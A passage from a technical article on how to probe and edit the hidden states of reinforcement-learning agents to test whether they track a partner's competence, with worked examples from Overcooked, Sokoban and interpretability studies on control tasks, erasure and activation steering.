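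Now suppose the trained agent's hidden state lets the probe recognise the individual partner in 30% of test episodes, and the probe is always right in those. Its accuracy $x$ in the other episodes must satisfy

$$0.3 + 0.7x = 0.80,$$

which gives $x \approx 0.71$. With unfamiliar partners, recognition no longer helps, and accuracy falls to about 0.71 everywhere. If the untrained network allows recognition in 10% of episodes, the same calculation takes it from 0.62 to 0.58.

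| What the probe reads | New episodes, familiar partners | Unfamiliar partners |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent's hidden state | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Untrained network's hidden state | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Visible correlates alone | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Trained agent's lead over the strongest control | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The smaller lead is also less certain. If the tester holds out eight partners and the lead varies between partners with a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of the mean lead is $0.25/\sqrt{8} \approx 0.09$. Rotating the partners so that each is held out once reduces this to about 0.04.

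### Probes that do the work themselves

A more powerful probe, such as a network with its own hidden layer, can find information that a linear probe misses. But it can also compute the partner's competence itself. If the hidden state stores the partner's last ten outcomes separately, the probe could learn to count the successes even if the agent never does.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn without relying on the structure it is supposed to find. Their probes read each word's part of speech from a language model's internal states. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control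 task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more powerful probe gained 0.1 points of accuracy on the real task and more than 20 on the meaningless one. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely changed its accuracy on the real task.

A control task for partners labels each one "fast" or "slow" by coin toss and keeps that label in all its episodes. A probe that predicts these labels in new episodes is recognising individual partners. But the result depends on the hidden state as well as the probe, because partners are easier to memorise when the agent's states distinguish them clearly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this kind of objection. Its own probing method scored 74% on a control task, which made it look like the least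 selective method compared, but the paper's other results suggested the opposite.

The coin-toss control is uninformative when the probe is tested on unfamiliar partners, because their random labels are impossible to predict. A powerful probe may still be estimating competence by counting outcomes recorded in the hidden states. The tester can check by training the same probe on an untrained network, which may also retain a record of outcomes but has not learned to turn it into an estimate of competence.

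### When both agents share a network

In self-play, both cooks share the same weights, so a probe meant to measure the partner's competence may measure the ego agent's instead. Suppose a tester collects hidden states from checkpoints early, midway and late in training, with each checkpoint playing beside a copy of itself. Weak agents then always have weak partners, so a probe could predict the partner's skill perfectly by detecting which checkpoint produced the hidden state.

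Sharing weights also gives the two agents' hidden states a common format. *ToM2Vec* (2026) uses this deliberately, training a language-model agent to produce internal summaries that match its partner's. The summaries can be matched directly because all the agents share one model. But the common format can mislead a tester. A pattern that means "I am about to serve" in one cook means the same in the other, so a probe intended to read the partner's state may be reading the agent's own. Testers can address this by probing one fixed ego agent, pairing it with separately trained partners at every skill level, and checking that the probe's output follows the partner's state when the two cooks are doing different things.

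### Reading a teammate's destination

An early study of this kind, *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022), probed agents' networks for what other agents would do. Three agents had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding. Each agent saw the positions of all the agents and landmarks, and chose its movements with a memoryless network with two hidden layers. The researchers recorded 4,000 episodes of 25 steps. For each step, they trained linear probes to predict from one agent's network where each of the others would end up.

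The first results were suspiciously good. Every agent had a favourite landmark, and one went to the same landmark in 99% of episodes, so a probe could do well by always giving the same answer. The agents covered all three landmarks in 55% of episodes with one another, but in only 31% when two of them were replaced by agents that always went to a fixed spot. The researchers then retrained the agents with their order shuffled in every episode, which weakened the preferences and made the agents more flexible. They covered all three landmarks in 43% of episodes with one another and 40% with the fixed agents.

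With the shuffled agents, probes on the first hidden layer predicted a teammate's destination with 55% to 80% accuracy, which rose as the episode went on. Probes on the second layer were less accurate, and probes on the raw observations or the chosen action were close to the 33% expected by chance. The researchers suggest that the first layer makes the teammates' plans explicit and the second is used mainly to choose the agent's own action.

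Two missing controls weaken this evidence. If the agents end up at three different landmarks, an agent's own destination rules out one of the three for each teammate. A probe that read only the agent's own plan could be right half the time, so 50% is a better baseline than 33%. The study also compared the trained first layer with the raw observations, but not with an untrained first layer. Finding the landmark nearest to a teammate requires comparing distances, which a linear probe cannot do from raw positions. Even a layer with random weights might make that easier. The highest accuracies are well above 50%, so the agents' networks very probably contained information about their teammates' destinations, but it is unclear how much of it training produced.

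*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) later reported a similar decline. Probes could read hidden subgoals from inside a sequence model, but their accuracy fell near the output layer once the model had trained for long enough. A tester who probes only the last layer may therefore miss an agent's model of its partner. Some of these declines are partly illusory. Hewitt and colleagues showed that part-of-speech information seemed to fade in a language model's later layers mainly because the portion already available in the input was fading. The portion not available in the input lasted much longer.

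### What blind agents remember

The agents in that study could see everything they needed, whereas those in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) had to rely on memory. Knowing only their own position and heading, the blind agents reached a given point in an unfamiliar house 95% of the time.

A linear probe on the hidden state detected with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision, although the agents had no collision sensor. Ten of the 3,072 numbers in the hidden state were enough for 96% accuracy. The researchers also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's final hidden state, and scored each plan by its overlap with the real one. The average overlap was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when the hidden state came from an untrained agent moved along the same path.

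This second experiment is a good model for partner probing because the untrained agent received the same experience as the trained one, the same kind of decoder read both memories, and all the test houses were new. The decoder was nonlinear, so the result shows that the memory contained information about the layout, but not that a weighted sum could extract it.

The agents' memories were also selective. Wijmans and colleagues decoded an agent's earlier positions less accurately when those positions were on a detour that had looped back on itself. They also found no conclusive evidence of maps in the memories of agents that could see, and they suspect that sight allowed easier solutions. Similarly, a cook that can see a pile of unserved soups may not need to remember that its partner is slow.

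### Reading a cook's skill

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to partner skill in Overcooked. They trained a linear classifier to predict from an agent's hidden state whether its partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training. Accuracy was above chance throughout the episode and rose as it went on. They found no such signal in a comparison agent trained by self-play.

However, the two agents differed in more than their partners. The first also learned to predict the kitchen's next state, which depends partly on the partner's actions, so reward alone may not have produced the information about competence. Partners from early in training also deliver fewer soups and move differently than later ones. Zhang and colleagues did not report a probe trained on these visible differences.

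They then applied the same classifiers, without retraining, to episodes with human partners. People the classifiers labelled as late-stage partners reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, though the labels matched experience only loosely. The classifiers had not been trained on these people, so recognition of individuals cannot explain the result, but counting soups still could.

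### Pictures of hidden states

Papers on hidden states often include a scatter plot in which each dot is one episode and its colour shows the partner's skill. To draw it, researchers compress the hidden state to two numbers with methods such as UMAP or t-SNE, which are designed to keep similar states close together. Separate clusters of colour suggest, but do not prove, that the agent has organised its memory by skill.

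Such a plot has no test set or error rate, and its settings affect how tightly the dots cluster. It can also hide a real signal. Suppose fast and slow partners differ by 2 units along one direction of the hidden state, with random variation of 0.2 units, while the kitchen's contents move the state by 10 units along several other directions. A linear probe would distinguish the partners with almost no mistakes, but a plot that preserves the largest differences would group the dots by kitchen and mix fast and slow partners together.

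The opposite error is also possible. Wijmans and colleagues plotted collisions with t-SNE and found clear clusters, but only after picking the ten numbers that best predicted collisions, so the clusters illustrate the probe's result without independently supporting it. As a sensible precaution, *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* repeats its tests on the full activations, without t-SNE or clustering.

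### When a probe fails

If a linear probe predicts the partner's skill no better than chance, the hidden state may contain no information about that skill, or it may contain the information in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

For example, suppose the hidden state stores the partner's current job as $j$ (+1 for serving, −1 for preparing) and how well the partner is doing it as $s$ (+1 for well, −1 for badly). A partner suits serving if it serves well or prepares badly, so that $js = +1$. Across an even mix of the four combinations, neither $j$ nor $s$ alone predicts which job suits the partner. A linear probe trained in the usual way gives both a weight of zero and performs at chance. The agent could still use the information, because its later layers are nonlinear.

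This happened with the board game Othello. Karvonen recounts that researchers at first needed nonlinear probes to read the board from a network trained on game records. Later researchers found that linear probes worked if they were trained to classify each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Colour depends on both ownership and whose turn it is, just as the partner's better job depends on both $j$ and $s$.

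A probe may also fail because it targets a variable that the agent doesn't need. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found little sign that an agent in a maze game with ghosts represented its whole future path, but a probe limited to the next 16 steps succeeded. In the landmark study, an agent only had to know whether its own landmark would stay free, which may be why probes for each teammate's destination never reached 100%. A probe for a partner's overall skill may likewise fail in a cook that only assigns jobs.

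*SkyNet* (2026) illustrates the risk of settling too soon on one explanation for a probe's failure. It used linear probes to estimate the total of an opponent's hidden cards and scored them by $R^2$, the share of the variation that a probe explains. $R^2$ was 0.168 for an agent trained with additional prediction tasks but negative for the ordinary agent, meaning that the probe did worse than always guessing the average. *SkyNet* concludes that the ordinary agent discards the information, but a linear probe would also fail if the agent encoded the information nonlinearly.

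To decide between the two readings, a tester can try a small nonlinear probe, with an untrained network as its control. The tester should also try the same linear probe on an oracle agent, whose hidden state ought to contain the partner's traits. If the linear probe fails there too, the probe may be unsuitable or there may be too little data. If it works on the oracle agent, but neither kind of probe beats its controls on the agent under test, the information is probably absent from that agent's hidden state.

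## Changing the hidden state to see whether behaviour follows

A probe can show that an agent's hidden state contains information about a partner's competence, but not that the agent acts on it. Differences in behaviour that match the partner's competence don't show this either. In one Cramped Room scene, the agent that Zhang and colleagues probed tended to move away from partners taken from early in training. But its hidden state probably held other information that set those partners apart, such as how they walked, and any of it could have caused the difference in behaviour.

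To separate these explanations, a tester can pause an episode, change only the part of the hidden state that encodes the partner's competence, and let the agent continue in the same kitchen with the same partner. If its choices shift to suit the new competence level, the agent was using that information. Mon-Williams and colleagues did not run this test on their Overcooked agents, so the evidence here comes from other tasks and other kinds of network.

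### Why decodable information may go unused

Suppose the next layer of the network multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a matrix $W$. Adding a vector $v$ for which $Wv = 0$ doesn't change the result, because $W(h+v) = Wh$. If the hidden state encodes the partner's competence along such a direction, a probe can read it perfectly even though it has no effect on the agent's choices.

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) treats the effect of a small edit on a language model as the product of three factors. Capacity is how strongly the later layers react to movement in the edited direction. Responsiveness is how far the context allows the probability of the intended output to change, and alignment is whether the reaction favours that output or some other. In the experiments, low capacity reduced the effect of an edit by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment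 could reverse it. The later layers were sensitive to the equivalent of only 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of those available, and probes often picked directions with little capacity. Restricting probes to the sensitive directions made edits 17% to 118% more effective and reduced the probes' accuracy at detecting the concept by only 3%.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. The features that a probe weighted most heavily had little overlap with those that affected the model's output. Removing the shared features changed the output far more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe used.

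Suppose an agent in the kitchen chooses between two jobs and picks one with probability $p$. A small push on its preference changes $p$ in proportion to $p(1-p)$, so the same push moves a probability of 50% about 25 times as far as a probability of 1%. A tester should therefore intervene when the agent could still plausibly choose either job, rather than when the state of the pot makes one job almost certain.

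### Adding a probe direction

The simplest intervention is to add a vector made from the probe's weights to the hidden state before the agent assigns a job. The tester makes this vector by subtracting the weights for "good at serving" from those for "good at preparing" and scaling the result to a chosen length. Adding it should make the agent send its partner to prepare more often, and subtracting it should have the opposite effect. For comparison, the tester also adds random vectors of the same length, since any large enough disturbance will change what an agent does.

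*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports the clearest success with a trained agent. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets. Its memory has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board. Probes could use the numbers for one square to predict whether the agent would later step onto that square and from which side, and in which direction it would push a box off that square.

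The researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates in per cent for edits to each layer.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
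|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random vectors were about as long as the probe's vectors, and they still made the agent take the longer route in more than a quarter of the levels. Their success in changing the agent's route varied widely, with a standard deviation of over 30 percentage points across five sets of vectors. A tester who used a single random vector could easily have picked one that worked well or one that did nothing.

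The edits concerned the agent's own plans, not a partner, and the 200 levels of each kind were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) tests its probes on hard levels instead, because most simple hand-made levels don't need long-term planning. Still, the edits steered the agent along a specific route over many steps, which is good evidence that it used the information the probes read.

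In *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, Cao (2026) tried to repeat this with a partner. Two agents start at the bottom of a 9 by 7 grid and have to reach separate goals through three corridors. Neither knows the other's goal, and they lose points if they collide. A probe on one agent's memory predicted which corridor its partner would take. Its F1 score rose from 0.344 (about chance) at the start to 0.903 by the fifth step.

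Cao then added the probe's vector for a corridor to the agent's memory during an episode. This slightly shifted the agent's next action probabilities but did not change its course. Only the vector for the right-hand corridor had a larger effect than a random vector, 1.35 times as large.

Cao's explanation is that the policy uses a different direction from the one that best predicts the partner's corridor. For example, suppose one number in the hidden state is $s + n$, where $s$ is the partner's skill and $n$ is how full the pot is, and another number is just $n$. The best linear probe for $s$ subtracts the second number from the first, so its weights are $(1, -1)$. But when the partner's skill changes, the state moves along $(1, 0)$. Adding the probe's weights to the state would also change the agent's memory of how full the pot is.

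The edit may have failed for other reasons. The agent could see its partner moving, so it may have corrected itself one step after the single edit, whereas the Sokoban researchers repeated their edits for as long as needed. The agent may also not have needed a long-range forecast if it could avoid collisions by watching where its partner was. The partner's position may also explain much of the probe's success by the fifth step. Cao adds that the two agents shared their weights, so the decodable intent may be a by-product of the shared network. The failed edit therefore shows that this vector did not control the agent, but the agent may still have used its partner's intent.

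In Overcooked, Cao added a probe vector for dishes to the 64 numbers of a ready-made agent's memory. The team's score fell by 20 points, the value of one soup. This drop is hard to interpret because the agent could deliver less soup if it misjudged where the dishes were or if it was just confused.

### Erasing a subspace

Instead of adding information, a tester can remove it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced this test for language models. In the example with two types of partner, let $d$ be the direction, scaled to length 1, between the average hidden states with each type, and let $\bar{h}$ be the overall average. The edit

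$$h' = h - d\,d^{\top}(h - \bar{h})$$

sets the state's position along $d$ to its average value and leaves all other directions alone. A newly trained linear probe should now fail to identify the partner's type. If the agent was using that information, it should assign jobs only about as well as it would with a stranger. In a recurrent agent, the tester has to repeat the edit at every step, or the agent will learn the partner's type again from the next few outcomes.

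Erasure can easily remove too much. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compared three methods on a language model that predicts words. The original method, INLP, trains a classifier, removes the directions it uses, and repeats until new classifiers fail. Mean projection removes one direction per category, based on the differences between category averages. LEACE provably removes everything that a linear probe could use. The model's accuracy was 94.1% before erasure. The table shows its accuracy in per cent after each method erased information about grammatical relations.

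| Method | Directions removed | After erasure | After removing as many random directions | After adding the true relations back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 779 | 8.7 | 4.7 | 87.1 |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5 | 94.0 | 96.8 |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8 | 93.7 | 96.6 |

INLP did far more damage than the other two methods, but removing 779 random directions did even more, so its result is not evidence about grammar. The other two methods lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 percentage points, while random removal hardly affected it. Adding the true relations back raised accuracy above its original level, so the labels probably helped the model as well as repairing the damage.

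A fall in an agent's score is even harder to interpret. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) describes a team of agents with separate "concept slots" in a StarCraft-style battle that they normally won every time. Switching off a slot associated with an agent's own condition cut the win rate to 0, and switching off one associated with a particular enemy cut it to 10%. Forcing slots to stay on also lowered the win rate. These results show that the agents depended on the slots, but not what they used each one for. To find that out, a tester has to check which decisions change and in what direction.

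### Replacing the competence part

The most informative intervention replaces the agent's estimate of its partner's competence with the estimate it would have had with a different partner. The tester takes the new value from a real episode, so they don't have to guess how large the edit should be.

1. Estimate the competence subspace. Average the agent's hidden states with each type of partner, over many partners and similar kitchen states, and take the directions in which the averages differ. Let $P$ be the projection onto those directions.
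2. Choose a recipient episode, in which the partner is good at serving, and a donor episode, in which the partner is good at preparing. Find a step in each where the agent has the same observation and is about to assign a job.
3. Replace the competence part of the recipient's hidden state with the donor's: $h' = h_{\text{recipient}} + P\,(h_{\text{donor}} - h_{\text{recipient}})$.
4. Record how often the agent now sends its partner to prepare, and repeat with many pairs of episodes.

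In an invented example, the agent sends its partner to prepare 25% of the time in the recipient episodes and 85% of the time in the donor episodes. With the replaced part, it does so 70% of the time. The effect is the share of the difference that the edit transfers:

$$\frac{0.70 - 0.25}{0.85 - 0.25} = 0.75.$$

As a control, the tester takes the same part of the state from an episode with another partner of the recipient's own type. The agent now sends its partner to prepare 28% of the time, so the effect is $0.03/0.60 = 0.05$. The behaviour therefore depends on the donor partner's type, while replacing part of the state or using a different partner of the same type makes little difference.

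| What the tester replaces | Sent to prepare | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 0 |
| Competence part, donor partner of the same type | 28% | 0.05 |
| Competence part, donor partner of the other type | 70% | 0.75 |
| Whole hidden state, donor partner of the other type | 85% | 1 |

The setup guarantees the result in the last row. The agent's next choice depends only on its hidden state, so replacing the whole state makes it act exactly as it would have in the donor episode. This would happen whatever the agent remembered, because the whole state also includes its plans, its memory of parts of the kitchen it can't currently see, and information about how far the episode has progressed.

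In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether part of a hidden state could guide an agent as well as the whole. Their agent typically needed about 250 steps to settle on a good route through a new maze, but only about 50 when they started it with the hidden state of an agent that had already learned the route. It still needed about 50 when they kept only the directions in that state that best matched the agent's behaviour and replaced the rest with noise. When they replaced those directions with noise and kept the rest, it needed about 250 again. Those directions therefore carried the useful memory, although the experiment does not show whether they encoded the maze or only the route.

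The same ambiguity arises in the kitchen, where an agent with a good preparer is usually about to give the order to prepare, so the directions that separate the two types of partner may also encode that order. The tester can reduce this problem by estimating the subspace from steps at which the agent was about to give both types the same order. The recipient and donor episodes should also match in the partner's last job and its outcome. Otherwise, the edit could appear to transfer an estimate of competence when it transferred only that job and outcome, which are all that a win-stay, lose-shift agent remembers.

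Testers can also compare the effect of replacing part of the state with the effect of replacing all of it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that when a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts, measured in log odds, add up to approximately the effect of the whole. On that scale, the part replaced in the invented example has 0.69 of the whole state's effect instead of 0.75, so the rest of the state has about 0.31. If a part has 1.3 times the whole state's effect, the rest must have an effect of about 0.3 in the opposite direction.

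This matters when a tester trains a direction to change behaviour instead of deriving it from averages. In one test, Tanyel and Ayvaz swapped parts of a language model's state between positive and negative film reviews. A direction trained to produce the opposite verdict moved the output three times as far as replacing the whole state did. Across 14 models, training the direction to match the effect of the whole input instead removed most of this excess. An effect larger than that of replacing the whole state therefore mostly reflects how the tester chose the direction, and is not stronger evidence that the agent uses it.

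### Beliefs about two interacting agents

*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of replacement to beliefs about two agents at once. The agents were small random machines, each with a few hidden internal states, and each machine's output was the other's input. The researchers trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the outputs. Because they knew the machines' rules, they could calculate what an ideal Bayesian observer would believe about each machine at every step.

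A linear probe recovered these beliefs with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992, and the beliefs about the two machines lay in separate subspaces. This high $R^2$ is less impressive than it looks because probes reached at least 0.83 on the untrained network when the researchers swapped the machines' roles. The interventions are better evidence that the network used the beliefs.

For each edit, the researchers replaced the network's belief about one machine with the belief from the same position in another sequence, and left its belief about the other machine alone. They compared the network's next prediction with that of an ideal observer who held this combination of beliefs. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between the unedited prediction and the ideal one. When they moved a belief only part of the way towards its new value, the prediction also moved part of the way, as it should if the network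 computes its predictions from the belief.

How they wrote the new belief into the network was crucial. Like Cao, they found that changing the state along a probe's direction could have little effect on behaviour. They therefore predicted the network's state from the beliefs, rather than the beliefs from the state, and used that fit to work out how to change the state. In the example of skill and the pot, this method would find $(1, 0)$ instead of $(1, -1)$.

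The method did not work for every pair of machines. In two setups that included a particular two-state machine, edits closed between 69% and 90% of the gap in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the edit left the prediction 41% further from the target than it was with no edit. Ehrlich and colleagues could not explain these failures.

These networks only predict sequences and never choose actions to earn a reward. Their beliefs are also about each machine's current state, which changes from step to step, unlike a partner's competence. The study shows that a network can keep separate, usable beliefs about two interacting agents, but it doesn't show whether reward alone would lead an agent to form such beliefs about a partner.

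### Correction by later evidence

Editing the agent's estimate of competence makes it wrong about the partner actually in the kitchen. If the agent keeps updating its estimate, it should at first send a poor preparer to prepare, then gradually return to the right assignment as it observes failures.

The delay should be longer when the donor episode contains more successes. A Bayesian observer that assumes a fixed partner needs about ten rounds to unlearn six successes, as it does after a partner swap, and would need about five to unlearn three. If the edit transferred only an instruction to prepare, there would be no reason to expect its effect to last longer when the donor's record was longer.

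But a fading effect does not by itself show that the agent is learning from evidence. Li and colleagues disturbed the hidden states of trained agents and found that the states quickly returned to their usual path. They attribute this to the network's own dynamics, which shrink small disturbances over time. To tell whether the agent is using evidence to correct the edit or the edit is just decaying, the tester can continue the same edited episode with different partners.

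| What the partner does after the edit | If the agent updates its estimate | If the edit simply decays |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares badly | Returns to the original assignment | Returns to the original assignment |
| Prepares well | Keeps the new assignment | Starts to return to the original assignment |
| Gets no chance to work | Keeps the new assignment, or drifts slowly towards having no preference | Returns to the original assignment |

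This test requires making the edit only once, because repeating it at every step, as in Sokoban, would overwrite whatever the agent learned.

### States the network never visits

An edit can also change behaviour by putting the network into a state that would never occur in normal play. Even a mixture of two natural states may be unnatural. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius $r$, including one at $(r, 0)$ and another at $(0, r)$. Taking the first coordinate from the first state and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, which is about $1.41r$ from the centre and therefore outside the circle. In the kitchen, the equivalent might be an agent that remembers ten quick deliveries by its partner but has been edited to estimate that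 this partner can hardly serve.

Such states may be harmless if their unusual features don't affect the later layers, but they can also activate a pathway that plays no part in normal behaviour. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how. Suppose one number in the state varies with the partner's type but the later layers don't use it, while a second number would affect the agent's choice but is always zero. If the tester replaces the part of the state along the diagonal between the two, a difference of 2 in the first number becomes a change of 1 in each. The agent's choice then changes because the second number is no longer zero, even though the agent never used either number to judge its partner in normal play.

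Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways of this sort in language models to see whether a tester could detect them. A common check measures how far the edited state is from the nearest natural one. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", this check did worse than chance, because edits that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states than other edits were. Another test worked better: they forced each unit in later layers back into the range it has in normal runs with the same output, then checked whether the edit still worked. But this test was much less reliable when every unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination of values was unusual.

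Hidden pathways may be rare unless someone plants them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on units outside their normal range. In a Qwen model, however, the figure was about 30% for one method that searched for a direction after Liu and Chen had excluded the most likely ones. The kitchen procedure averages over partner types and doesn't search for whatever changes behaviour, so it is less likely to find such a pathway.

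The size of an edit matters too. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) studies steering vectors, which researchers add to a language model's state to make it perform a task. The study tests whether successful steering recreates the state the model naturally reaches when it does the task. As a reference, the researchers copied the natural state into the chosen layer and every later one. The table shows how much of the effect of this copying other edits achieved.

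| Edit at one layer | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the natural state | 1% | −2% |
| Add the steering vector, scaled to the natural difference | 1% | 2% |
| Add the steering vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |

At full strength, the vectors were 77 and 26 times as large as the natural difference. In Qwen, three other meaningful vectors of the same size had at least as strong an effect as the intended one, while a random vector reached 18%. In Llama, no comparison vector exceeded 9%. Steering therefore changed the output without recreating the natural state at that layer. However, Shih and colleagues tested only one task and one layer per model, and chose both because steering worked well there.

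A tester who edits an agent's hidden state should report how large the edit is compared with the usual difference in that state between the two types of partner. If the agent's behaviour changes only when the edit is 20 times that difference, the change is weak evidence that the agent normally relies on that part of its state.

### A changed estimate or a changed answer

The same study also shows how to tell whether an edit has changed something the network later uses. Shih and colleagues trained language models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of that state was a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. The researchers flipped the bit inside the network but left the written text unchanged, then checked whether the model applied the next move to the edited state or the original one.

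In two versions of the task, the model's answers matched the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after equally complex edits in random directions. When the researchers changed the next move but kept the same edit, the model's answer changed accordingly. An edit that merely pushed the model towards a particular answer would have produced that answer regardless of the next move.

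A tester can apply the same idea to the kitchen by making one edit and then giving the agent different decisions. Suppose the edit changes the agent's estimate of its partner from a good server to a poor one. When a soup is ready, the agent should serve it itself instead of sending its partner, but when there is nothing to serve, the edit should make little difference. If the agent orders its partner to prepare in both situations, the edit has probably changed an order and not an estimate of competence.

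## A published study of competence, assessed test by test

Mon-Williams and colleagues published their kitchen study at NeurIPS 2025. They paired agents that had no built-in way of modelling a partner with unfamiliar partners, switched the partner mid-episode and probed the agents' hidden states. They concluded that partner models can arise from reward alone, provided the agent can influence what its partner does. Their behavioural evidence is stronger than their evidence from inside the network, mostly because of the inputs the probes received.

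### The agents and their partners

The ego agent's memory is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common recurrent layer, with a hidden state of 128 numbers. The researchers trained it by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that improves a policy in small steps. Training ran for 15 million time steps, although the paper's table of settings lists 10 million. The agent received a reward for each soup delivered. For the first 5 million steps, it also received a shrinking bonus for putting onions in the pot and cooking the right recipe. It received no reward for predicting or describing its partner.

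Every partner uses the same two networks, one for preparing ingredients and one for serving. Partners differ only in their two delays, the number of steps they must wait between actions on each job. A partner with a delay of 9, for example, acts on one step in ten. For each training partner, the researchers drew the two delays independently from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9. For testing, they used 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10. The ego agent always has a delay of 2 and has one extra action, which sets the partner's job.

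This is a clean way to vary competence because all partners share the same networks, so none has a distinctive way of moving or choice of pot that could reveal its skill.

The researchers compared four kinds of agent in five kitchens, none larger than five tiles by five. They chose kitchens that reward working together.

| Agent | Memory | Partners in training | Sets the partner's job |
|---|---|---|---|
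| Full | GRU | Many | Yes |
| Memoryless | None | Many | Yes |
| Single-partner | GRU | One | Yes |
| Non-influential | GRU | Many | No |

The study did not include an oracle agent, so the results show which agents did better but not how close any of them came to the best possible score.

### Work with unfamiliar partners

The researchers tested the full, memoryless and single-partner agents with eight combinations of delays in each kitchen. The full agent earned the most reward and produced soup fastest. It also matched partners to jobs best. The faster a partner was at preparing compared with serving, the more time the partner spent preparing. Mon-Williams and colleagues plot these results but do not state the scores in the text.

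The test partners were only moderately new. Delays of 2 and 3 also occurred in training, 8 lies between the training delays of 7 and 9, and a partner with a delay of 10 is barely slower than one with a delay of 9. Only the delay of 0 differs greatly from training, because it makes a partner twice as fast as any the agent trained with. According to the appendix, the agent had not met any of the 24 test partners. But the listed test values allow only 25 combinations, and four of those also occur in training, so at least three of the 24 must have been familiar. An agent that treated each test partner as the most similar training partner would probably have done well with nearly all of them.

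The job assignments rule out more explanations than the scores do. A fixed assignment would produce no link between a partner's speed and its job. The pot rule would keep partners longest on the job they are slowest at, which is the opposite of what the researchers observed. Suppose that preparing a soup and serving it take ten actions each, and the partner alternates between the jobs as the pot requires. A partner with delays of 1 for preparing and 9 for serving needs 20 steps to prepare and 100 to serve, so it spends only 17% of its time preparing. With the delays reversed, it would spend 83% of its time preparing.

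A timer rule does fit the results. The agent could tell its partner to change jobs whenever the partner has stood still for more than, say, five steps. A partner with delays of 2 and 8 would soon end up on its faster job and stay there. The memoryless agent could not follow this rule because it cannot count steps, and the single-partner agent would have had little reason to learn it. But the timer tracks only how long the partner has currently been standing still, which is not a lasting trait.

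The test partners could reveal whether an agent relies on a timer. In 12 of the 25 combinations, one delay is short (0, 2 or 3) and the other is long (8 or 10), so a timer is enough to find the faster job. In eight others, the delays differ but are both short or both long. With delays of 2 and 3, the timer never goes off, and the partner stays on whichever job it had first. With delays of 8 and 10, the timer goes off on both jobs, and the partner keeps switching. An agent that had estimated both delays could still favour the faster job in these eight combinations. The published correlation pools the combinations, so it does not show whether the full agent did so.

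An agent could pass this test with a very short memory. Each partner's delay is constant, so a single pause is enough to measure it exactly. Remembering only the latest pause on each job therefore works as well as keeping a long record, and the study cannot distinguish between the two.

The memoryless agent's low score is also less informative than it looks. The paper does not say whether the agent can see its partner's current job. If it cannot, a memoryless agent has no record of the orders it has given, and would do badly even if all partners were equally fast. The single-partner agent had the same memory as the full agent and still did worse, so memory alone was not enough to match the full agent.

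### What the probes read

The researchers recorded 20 episodes with each of 46 partners for every recurrent agent in every kitchen. They then trained linear probes to predict the partner's delay at one job from the agent's internal state. At the first step, the probes did no better than a probe trained on random numbers, so the opening scene did not reveal the partner's speed. Accuracy then rose during the episode for all three recurrent agents, and was highest for the full agent and lowest for the non-influential one.

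The probes did not read individual hidden states, however. To predict a delay at step $t$, each probe received the average of all the hidden states up to that step:

$$\bar{h}_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} h_k.$$

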